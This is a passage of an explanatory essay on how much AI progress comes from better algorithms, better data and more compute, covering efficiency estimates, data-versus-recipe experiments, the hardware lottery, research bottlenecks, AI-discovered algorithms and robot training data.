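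If we compare the same models with an ordinary Transformer, the gain is a constant factor of 2, so its growth rate is zero. Both figures are correct. The comparison with LSTMs measures how much compute the 2017 invention saves at today's scale, and the comparison with an ordinary Transformer tests whether methods are still improving.

A trend like the one Ho and colleagues fitted cannot distinguish these cases. Their main formula makes software efficiency depend only on the date, so when compute and the benefit of an old invention grow together, the formula counts the growing benefit as new software progress every year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post by a self-described non-expert, concludes that much of the eight-month halving time is an artefact of this kind. Its writer guesses that core methods, apart from the Transformer and good settings for training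 it, have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers it settled that the usual formula, which multiplies training compute by software efficiency, is wrong. It offers an extreme alternative:

*capability = min(A, T) × T*

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them.

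### Objections to both studies

The 3,360-fold total depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the researchers extended their trend lines by at least five orders of magnitude. An earlier version of the study, which extrapolated to 10²³ operations, gave a total of more than 20,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the slopes matter by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, while keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of it, so that conclusion depends less on the slopes than the total does.

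The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, but hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments could also have underestimated Transformers, because they used passages of only 128 tokens (words or parts of words), and Transformers may have a larger advantage on longer passages. The experiments did not compare different sets of training text either, and better data may account for much of the progress they leave unexplained.

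*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a different problem with the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Their formula treats all laboratories as having equally good software at any given time, but some have better methods than others, and this affects how much compute they choose to use. If laboratories with better methods also train larger models, the formula attributes some of the gains from those methods to compute. If they use their better methods to save compute, it underestimates compute's contribution.

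Anson Ho, a lead author on the 2024 study, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. He wrote that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than his own estimate. At that rate, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months.

### Estimates of faster progress

Ho nevertheless thinks that software is improving faster than his 2024 study suggested. His best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it falls between twofold and fiftyfold. Unlike the 2024 study, this estimate includes the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text.

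Several newer studies support a faster rate. They measure how well models do on tests of knowledge and reasoning rather than how well they predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many such tests on one scale to compare models across them. Epoch AI reports that the paper's main estimate is sixfold a year and that Aaron Scher estimated twentyfold in 2025.

| Estimate | What the models do | Annual fall in training compute needed | Range |
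|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Recognise images | 1.7× | |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Recognise images | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Predict text | 2.1× | |
| Ho and colleagues | Predict text | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Pass many tests | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | Pass many tests | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | General capability | 10× | 2× to 50× |

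The range for Ho and colleagues is based on updated data and is wider than the one they first published. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared too few models to check whether the gains depend on scale.

Compute's share of progress depends heavily on which estimate of the rate of software improvement is right. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and software improves threefold, compute accounts for 56 per cent of the annual growth in effective compute. At Ho's best guess of tenfold for software, compute's share is 38 per cent. Across his range of twofold to 50-fold, the share falls from 67 to 27 per cent.

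Ho himself finds it hard to explain a tenfold yearly gain in software efficiency by methods alone. The language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate software would have become about a million times as efficient. The two models' designs differ too little to make that plausible. He thinks better data explains much of the gain, and improvements whose benefit depends on scale explain some of the rest.

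Some of the apparent gain in efficiency may also come from undercounting compute. Developers often train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Studies usually count only the small model's compute, even though the small model could not have reached that standard without the large one.

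### What falling prices add

Prices are falling even faster than most of these estimates of training compute. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In one example, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than average, dropping 750-fold from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

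But these are the costs of using a model, not training it, and they reflect changes in both hardware and software. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an Epoch AI figure that the computing power available for a dollar grows by 30 per cent a year. Dividing the 13-fold annual fall by 1.3 leaves a tenfold fall, which still reflects smaller models, better data and competition between sellers as well as better methods. The post also cites *Price of Progress*, a study led by Gundlach, which looked only at open models to control for competition and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a fall of about threefold a year, most of which the post attributes to distillation into smaller models.

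Training has become cheaper for a similar mixture of reasons. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and a program called nanochat now matches it on one set of tests for $73, roughly 600 times less. The post reporting this result attributes 6-fold of the reduction to cheaper hardware, 5-fold to better learning methods, 2.5-fold to more efficient use of the chips and 8-fold to better data. On a logarithmic scale, hardware's share is 28 per cent. These factors are guesses, but hardware's share would stay below half even if one of them were far off. Compute's share is much higher for the largest models, because their developers also spent far more on computing as it became cheaper.

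## Is data the real driver?

Moravec and McCarthy argued about computers and ideas and hardly mentioned the examples a program learns from. In 2016 Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested that this data might have been the real limit. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, he supported this by comparing the age of the method with the age of the data for six well-known advances.

| Advance | Age of the method | Age of the dataset |
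|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition at what he calls human level, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's translation from Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | 17 years | Under a year |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet comes close to people at classifying objects, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| A DeepMind program matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |
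| Average | 18 years | Under 3 years |

Wissner-Gross inferred that good published algorithms often go unused until a suitable dataset is available. He thought prioritizing datasets might bring breakthroughs ten times sooner.

The difference between the columns depends heavily on how he chose the dates. He dated each method by its earliest version, although he says five of the six programs used a "variant" of it. But he dated Watson's documents, which came from Wikipedia and similar sources, by their last update. He counted GoogLeNet's method as 25 years old because convolutional networks are that old, but GoogLeNet also used dropout, which is newer than ImageNet.

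Two of the datasets are also doubtful. Deep Blue's library of grandmaster games was one of several aids, and the machine depended far more on its chess chips. The Atari "dataset" is a set of games, and the program produced its own examples by playing them. Wissner-Gross's table does not list the age of the hardware, which was very new in Deep Blue's case.

The textbook chapter *Datasets* points out that a dataset helps define the problem that researchers go on to solve. This also partly explains the short delay between dataset and breakthrough. For example, nobody could have announced near-human results on ImageNet's 1,000 categories before ImageNet existed.

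AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a good counterexample to the idea that data sets the pace. Its developer John Jumper told Science Friday that scientists had spent more than 50 years collecting about 200,000 protein structures, at roughly $100,000 each. DeepMind applied a new method to this existing data. According to *John Jumper* (2025), a summary of one of his talks, AlphaFold 2 was at least as accurate as the first AlphaFold when trained on only 1 per cent of the data. Jumper concluded that research had been "worth 100-fold" of data. At $100,000 each, collecting a hundred times as many structures would have cost about $2 trillion.

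Jack Morris has since made a similar argument about language models. In Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, he ties each of four breakthroughs to a new source of data. Lists like these can show that data was necessary, but every breakthrough on them also needed a method and computing power.

### Better data that passes for better algorithms

Most estimates of software progress combine data and methods in one figure. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that data accounts for a large part of that progress. His main example compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's newer Qwen3. He considers their designs and training set-ups practically identical, yet Qwen3 does far better on tests. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions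 that AI models had written.

Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child prepared since birth for one exam. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't include them. The benefit of better data therefore depends on what the test measures. This may be one reason studies that use tests of knowledge and reasoning find faster software progress than studies of text prediction. For text prediction, Gundlach and colleagues treated their threefold figure for better data as a highly uncertain upper limit.

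Developers behave as if data matters. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply examples written or labelled by people, each had revenue of about $1 billion. He likens buying this data to building the expert systems of earlier decades, except that developers now pay experts for worked examples instead of rules. Brooks had made a similar complaint about labelled pictures. Millidge describes his own evidence, however, as "theoretically just vibes".

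Distillation, or training on another model's output, gives the clearest numbers, such as DistilBERT's 33-fold reduction in training compute. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks distillation and synthetic data (examples that a model generates) are the strongest part of Millidge's case. He is not sure they account for the measured progress, because some studies tried to exclude models trained in these ways and still found very fast progress. A developer whose best model took 10²⁵ operations to train can use distillation to reproduce its abilities with less compute, but not to get a better model for the same 10²⁵.

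In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel goes further and infers that data drives most progress. He notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and that competitors can collect a model's answers through its public interface and train on them but can't copy its training tricks that way. This is weak evidence because competitors also read published methods, and the answers they collect would not exist without the computing power and methods behind the original model.

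Comparisons of released models have the same problem. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of models from 2023 on the HellaSwag test with about a tenth of the compute. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Steven Byrnes's post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, presents this as a large gain that involved neither distillation nor synthetic data. Byrnes answered that DeepMind's text collection contained about 20 times as much material from books, but granted that better methods could also explain the result. Millidge had suggested separating the effects of data and design by training an old and a new design on both old and new data, with the same compute each time.

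### Crossing recipes with texts

In September 2026 Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment of this kind on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one public text dataset and one published recipe, meaning a model design with its training settings. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts, to the far larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb.

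They trained one model for each of the 49 combinations of recipe and text, much as Fichte and colleagues had run old and new solvers on old and new computers. This separates the effect of the recipe from the effect of the text, because any two models that share one differ only in the other.

Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. Scoring them on error in predicting text would have been unfair, because each model would do best on text like its own training data. At each of five levels of training compute, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text. They then calculated how much less compute an improved model needed to match the older one's score.

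At 10¹⁹ operations, better text gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times as large, which is 12 divided by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale it is 1.9 times as large, so data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

They also concluded that the two gains are mostly independent. Assuming that each recipe and each text adds a fixed number of points to the score explains 88 per cent of the variation across the grid. But independent gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold should multiply to about 44-fold, and they report a gain of 1.57-fold a year for both changes together, or only about 15-fold over six years. If both separate gains start from the 2019 combination, data's share of the combined gain is 92 per cent when we credit it first and 52 per cent when we credit it second. Data's share is larger than the recipe's either way,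 but possibly only slightly.

The experiment's largest runs used only about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's training compute, and Patel and Han give two reasons why the balance may differ for large models. First, the choice of text matters a great deal for a small model because it has little capacity. A large model can learn from messier text, and strict filtering might leave so little that developers would have to repeat it dozens of times. Second, newer recipes may be valuable mainly because they make large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within the available memory, which are rarely problems for small runs.

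The design also leaves out the two biggest improvements in methods that Gundlach and colleagues identified. Every recipe uses a Transformer, so the comparison excludes the gain from switching from LSTMs. Patel and Han found the best balance of model size and amount of text for each combination, so it also excludes the gain from correcting Kaplan's rule.

The choice of tests affected the results too. The Pile did worse than OpenWebText, an earlier collection, probably because its code, patents and scientific papers were little help with English multiple-choice questions. A coding test might have ranked the two differently. Finally, most of the collections are selections from the same crawl of the web. Developers can't keep getting gains by selecting from a fixed stock of text, and Patel and Han did not test how far synthetic data can extend it.

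### Computing power that turns into data

Better data comes partly from computing power and methods. The makers of recent text collections train models to predict which pages will be useful. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, observed that researchers could find many such improvements by training models on different texts and comparing the results. Moravec thought slow computers prevented this kind of trial and error.

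Reinforcement learning produces data more directly. A model attempts the same problem hundreds or thousands of times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Patel calls this a kind of synthetic data generation, because the developer uses computing power to find good examples. The method works only if the model already succeeds occasionally, which Millidge attributes to earlier training data.

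Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that good data will become harder to produce. Until now, developers have improved data largely by drawing on what people already know, by filtering it and paying experts. Once models surpass the best experts, AI systems will have to use scarce compute to construct better examples than any that exist.

Computing power can also help models learn more from the same amount of text, which matters because training compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes training on just 200 million tokens with no limit on compute, using stronger measures against memorisation and combining several separately trained models. It estimates that its baseline would need 5.17 times as much data to reach the same error. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that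 ten models with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from a billion. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that hiding parts of the input during training takes more compute but improves what the model learns from the same text.

Larger machines also made larger datasets worth collecting. In the scaling law that Ho and colleagues start from, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, adding text (D) without enlarging the model (N) cannot bring the error (L) below E + A/N^α. ImageNet would likewise have been of little use with the computers of 1979.

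### How do people manage with so little data?

Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, at 2,000 words an hour. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as much. If models need that much data only because their methods are poor, then a shortage of data results from a lack of better ideas.

Larger models learn more from each example, but the same formula suggests that size alone can't close the gap. An infinitely large model would eliminate the term A/N^α. When developers have divided their compute in the best way, this term is about 0.8 times as large as the data term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.8 before the error returned to its old level. With Hoffmann and colleagues' value of 0.28 for β, that would save a factor of about nine in data:

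*1.8^(1/0.28) ≈ 8*, or closer to 9 without rounding

Patel puts the saving at about ten and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a forum post from June 2026, objects that this compares an experienced person with an untrained network. It cites an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the familiar objects in a simple video game. Players took under two minutes to finish the original game and more than twenty to finish the disguised version. Children also learn from sight, sound and touch, which could provide as much data as a language model's training text. Patel answers that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent, though they receive far less sensory data.

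Some methods already reduce the need for real experience. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of how a game works and uses it to simulate possible moves. After about two hours of play per game, its median score on a set of Atari games was above the human benchmark, but it did badly at games that require long exploration. Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings, without playing the game during training. It did much better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data.

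Driving is the hardest case to settle. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles. The post attributes much of this gap to the car's computer. Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which limits it to a model thousands of times smaller than a human brain, if one parameter counts as one synapse. A smaller model needs more examples to learn from.

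Byrnes replied in the comments that no existing program could spend the equivalent of eighteen years on games, videos and books, take thirty hours of driving lessons and then drive as well as a person. The post's author agreed that a few ideas are missing, but gave about a 60 per cent chance that a much larger model similar to EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving. That model would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current computer. Byrnes expects the missing methods to need far less hardware, and has guessed that one gaming graphics chip could train a system with human-level intelligence.

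## Do better methods themselves depend on computing power?

Byrnes guessed how much hardware it would take to train a system once somebody knows how. Finding out how may take far more. Software progress depends partly on hardware, though studies that divide progress between the two treat them as separate inputs. Researchers need computing power for experiments, they tend to pick methods that suit the available chips, and some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones.

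### What it cost to find the methods

Moravec complained in 1976 that slow machines allowed too few trials. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing such trials have taken for language models. It lists 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and, for each one, adds up the training compute of the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The table shows a few of these innovations.

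| Innovation | Year | Training compute of the experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do a Transformer's arithmetic | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Hoffmann's rule for balancing model size and text | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

The Transformer experiments used little computing power by recent standards, about one eight-thousandth of what it took to train GPT-3. But they still used 60 times as much as training AlexNet did, and they would have taken Stanford's KL-10 more than 800,000 years.

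Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no training compute. Most of them are faster ways to do the same arithmetic, so researchers could check the answers without training a model. Several still needed hundreds of chips for a short test.

Barnett then estimated that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations if no project could use more than GPT-2's training compute. The share was also about half under a limit of eight H100s, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2023. He concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically, and that US export controls on chips probably don't slow it much in rival countries either.

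His own table gives reasons for doubt. The two limits block different innovations, and together they would have left only 13 or 14 of the 36. All eight innovations from 2024 used more than GPT-2's training compute. Among innovations that needed any real training, training compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar could buy grew only 1.3-fold, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues, the median such innovation in 2028 will use about 10²⁴ FLOP.

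Barnett's figures understate the computing power that laboratories used, because he counted only published experiments and left out failures, earlier work and everything that closed laboratories keep secret. The missing part could be large, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Barnett's figures may still overstate how much computing power laboratories needed, because researchers with less of it would have run smaller experiments and abandoned the unpromising ones sooner.

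### Ideas that suited the chips

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. She calls this winning the hardware lottery.

Her main example is neural networks. By 1989 researchers had combined back-propagation with convolutional networks, but most of the field took decades more to accept them. Hooker attributes much of the delay to ordinary processors, which work through instructions one at a time and fetch data from memory through a single channel. A neural network mostly needs huge numbers of simple multiplications that could all happen at once. Engineers did build parallel machines in the 1980s, but they designed most of them for logic programs. Graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be what neural networks needed. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor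 cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later, Hooker reports, another group did the same job with two cores and four graphics chips.

Moravec's MIPS figures measure how fast a computer is but not what kind of work suits it, which complicates his history. Still, hardware can't explain the whole delay. ALVINN steered a van with an ordinary workstation in the 1980s, and AlexNet needed a large set of labelled pictures as well as graphics chips.

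Hooker thinks specialised chips make the problem worse. Capsule networks, a design meant to overcome some weaknesses of convolutional networks, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for standard neural networks. Nobody knows whether they would have succeeded on different hardware, and Hooker admits this is hard to test. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, an alternative way to generate text, now that manufacturers tune their chips for Transformers.

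Researchers can in turn influence chip design. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which helps create a market for it. But by Hooker's 2020 figures, a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so manufacturers prefer methods that already have many users.

The usual measures of software progress miss much of this dependence on computing power. A compute-equivalent gain counts operations, regardless of how fast a chip performs them. An LSTM reads text in order, which leaves much of a graphics chip idle, whereas a Transformer in training can process a whole passage at once. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two by operations, so their comparison left out that advantage.

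### Cheap to find, valuable at scale

Of the two scale-dependent improvements that dominate their results, the Transformer would probably have been easier for a small laboratory to find than Hoffmann's rule. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer already had a sixfold advantage over the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations, so small experiments were enough to show that it was better. Hoffmann's rule and Kaplan's earlier one perform about equally well at 10²⁰ operations and differ greatly only well above that. Hoffmann's group used about 2,600 times as much compute as the Transformer's inventors.

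*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) divides improvements into those that depend on large amounts of compute and those that don't. Three compute-independent improvements together gave a 3.5-fold gain on a small language model. The paper concludes that the largest gains come from compute-dependent methods, but it tested only one of these and relied on earlier publications for the rest. It also doesn't distinguish between the compute needed to benefit from a method and the compute needed to discover it, which were very different for the Transformer.

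Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the results by Gundlach and colleagues to show how much the benefits of better methods depend on scale. Better methods gave a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in training compute, but would have given a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. The calculation may understate this difference because it assumes that mixture-of-experts models give a constant twofold gain, while other studies have found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that grow with scale.

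Forethought adds that scale makes good methods easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly that somebody would soon see its value. Faster machines would then help researchers both by allowing more experiments and by making the differences between methods more obvious.

But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers found methods that work best at scale because they were looking for them. They expected more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount. A laboratory that expected no growth would have had no use for a method that helped only in huge training runs, and no way to test one. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods for small runs and make more progress than the past record suggests. The record offers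 no test of this, because training compute grew throughout the period.

### Can more researchers make up for less computing power?

Economists have a standard formula that could serve as the equation Hanson found missing from Moravec's model:

*F = [γ × Kʳ + (1 − γ) × Lʳ]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ*

F is the effective research effort, K is the computing power available for research, and L is the researchers' labour. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, reflects how much computing power matters relative to labour. The formula is a kind of weighted average. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by designing their experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits F. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

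The table shows how much a laboratory's research effort grows when it adds researchers but keeps its computing power fixed, assuming that it starts with one unit of each and that both inputs have equal weight.

| Elasticity σ | Twice the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47× | 330× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 1.33× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

If the number of researchers doubles, σ hardly matters unless it is close to zero. It matters a great deal if the number grows a thousandfold, which is roughly the increase people imagine if AI systems take over research. If σ is 0.5, adding researchers could never more than double the research effort.

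Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that σ was 2.58 across OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. σ is above 1 if a company uses over 1 per cent more computing per employee when the price of computing falls by 1 per cent relative to wages, which suggests it is treating computing as a good substitute for people.

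They then assumed instead that progress depends on the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that an experiment of this size became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

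The data are too weak to decide between the two. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, which implies that the number of large experiments never changed. When they calculated computing prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1.

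Which of the two estimates is better depends on whether the results of small experiments hold at large scale. They did for the Transformer, but Kaplan's group drew wrong conclusions from small experiments.

### Chinese laboratories with less hardware

Good methods do not seem to require the most hardware. Chinese laboratories have far less hardware than their American rivals, partly because of US export controls, yet their best models trail by only months. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training of DeepSeek-V3, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest version of Llama 3.1.

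A laboratory that follows others doesn't have to discover everything itself. Barnett catalogued 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, only five of which DeepSeek had developed. It could read about the others, already knowing that they worked. Laboratories can also train their models on a leading model's answers, and so benefit from computing power that somebody else paid for.

DeepSeek's own innovations also took a lot of computing. By Barnett's figures, the experiments behind those five used 5.4 × 10²³ operations in total, about 1.7 times GPT-3's training compute. The small gap is therefore good evidence that methods can spread without much computing, but poor evidence that they can be discovered without it.

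### Algorithms that AI systems found

AI agents weaken Moravec's objection to giving supercomputers to only ten researchers, because a laboratory with enough chips can now run thousands of agents as researchers. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Running for 88 hours, the agents did about as much work as one agent could do in a hundred years without a break.

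The result was a proof, but OpenAI's systems have also found algorithms. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies, has needed about N log N operations for N samples since 1965. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that needs fewer. On 24 November it proved that the minimum is essentially N times the square root of log N (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). This minimum holds for linear circuits, a standard theoretical model in which each step multiplies two values by constants and adds them.

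Another of the new algorithms multiplies large whole numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. Harvey (2026) writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that mathematicians had widely believed this was impossible, whereas most of the other results released with it "were at least supposed to be true". So these systems can do more than improve existing methods. McCarthy said AI lacked ideas, and people can now get some ideas by paying for computing power.

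So far, few of these ideas have made computers more useful. For a million samples, the new Fourier method would reduce the work by a factor of only about 4.5 even if it had no overhead, and its overhead is very large. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, calls the October method faster only "in some VERY theoretical sense". Most of the recent discoveries are what Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *What AI math is like*, calls "galactic", meaning they save time only on inputs far larger than any practical problem. However, Whitfill and Wu report that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, has already found more modest improvements that cut the time needed to train language models by 1 per cent.

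Spending more on agents also has limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns from paying people to do the same work fell much more slowly. OpenAI evidently still finds agents worth the money, since the share of its research computing used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

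### What this means for forecasts

A forecast that extrapolates hardware alone can be right for years, because better methods tend to arrive along with better hardware. But it usually counts only the computing power needed to run or train the finished system. If OpenAI's experience in 2024 is typical, the experiments done to develop a system take nine times as much computing power as the final training run, so a forecaster who leaves them out underestimates the requirement tenfold. If computing prices fall at the rate Grace estimated, the predicted date will be four years too early, unless developers spend more to make up the difference.

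Forecasts that assume progress by software alone have a bigger problem. If compute stopped growing, a forecaster who extended the past 21,400-fold gain from better methods over eight years would predict a gain of about 500-fold over the next five. Extending the 155-fold gain, which holds compute fixed, would give only 23-fold, and most of that 155-fold gain came from a single invention, the Transformer.

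Forethought warns that the lower figure isn't a safe forecast either. Each new level of compute may make a different set of methods worth finding, and nobody knows how many remain at today's level. This uncertainty also affects policy. If most improvements need scale, a limit on the size of training runs would work better than past trends suggest, because methods found under the limit would bring smaller gains. But if governments let training runs keep growing and tried only to hold back new methods, their task would get harder, because those methods would become more obvious every year.

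*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also estimates what it would take for AI research to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many tests, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Engineers at Anthropic reported working four times as fast with a model about 16 points above the one available in early 2025. That comes to about 9 per cent a point, below the required 15, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. But the benefit per point has been rising, so the calculation doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

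## What limits robots in 2026?

In 2003 Moravec expected that by 2020 robots with 10,000 MIPS would do almost any simple chore. Robots can now carry far more computing power than that, but many chores are still hard for them. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which leading language models controlled a simulated humanoid. Each model practised every task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes.

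Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation trial. But in 90 attempts to load a dish into a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 trials across the ten tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. The robot's hands were simulated, so mechanical faults can't explain the failures.

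### From camera images to movements

Many robots that handle objects now run a vision-language-action model, which takes in pictures and a written instruction and produces movements. Google's researchers built the first one, RT-2, in 2023 by taking a language model that could already interpret pictures and training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

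Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, describe a recent design that repeats four steps:

1. A vision network turns the camera images into tokens, so that the language model can process them together with the words of the instruction.
2. The language model works on all the tokens but writes no text. The program stops it after 20 of its 40 layers and takes the numbers computed so far.
3. A smaller network, the action head, combines these numbers with the robot's current state and produces a short sequence of movements called a chunk. In one set of tests a chunk had 16 movements.
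4. The robot carries out the first eight, then takes new pictures and starts again.

The action head learns from recordings of a robot doing the task correctly. For each recorded chunk, A, the training program generates random noise, ε, and mixes the two:

*mixture = (1 − τ) × ε + τ × A*

When τ is 0 the mixture is pure noise, and when τ is 1 it is the recording. The network learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the recording. When the robot runs, the network starts from fresh noise and takes four steps in the direction it predicts. Starting from noise lets it settle on one of several good movements. Averaging them could be useless, because the average of a path to the left of a cup and a path to the right would run into the cup.

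The recordings often come from teleoperation. A person uses controls to guide the robot through a task such as folding a shirt, while a computer records the camera images and the robot's state (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). During training, the model predicts the next action at each moment of the recording, and the program adjusts the model's parameters to bring the prediction closer to what the person did.

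Teleoperation produces recordings that match what the robot can physically do. But each recording requires a robot and an operator's time, and the operator often can't feel what the robot is touching. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

### The 100,000-year gap

Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but no comparable stock of robot recordings exists. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset then reported contained about one year of recordings, which many people and robots working in parallel had collected in under a year.

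The figure is easy to check for text alone. At three quarters of a word per token, 15 trillion tokens is about 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 86,000 years to read them.

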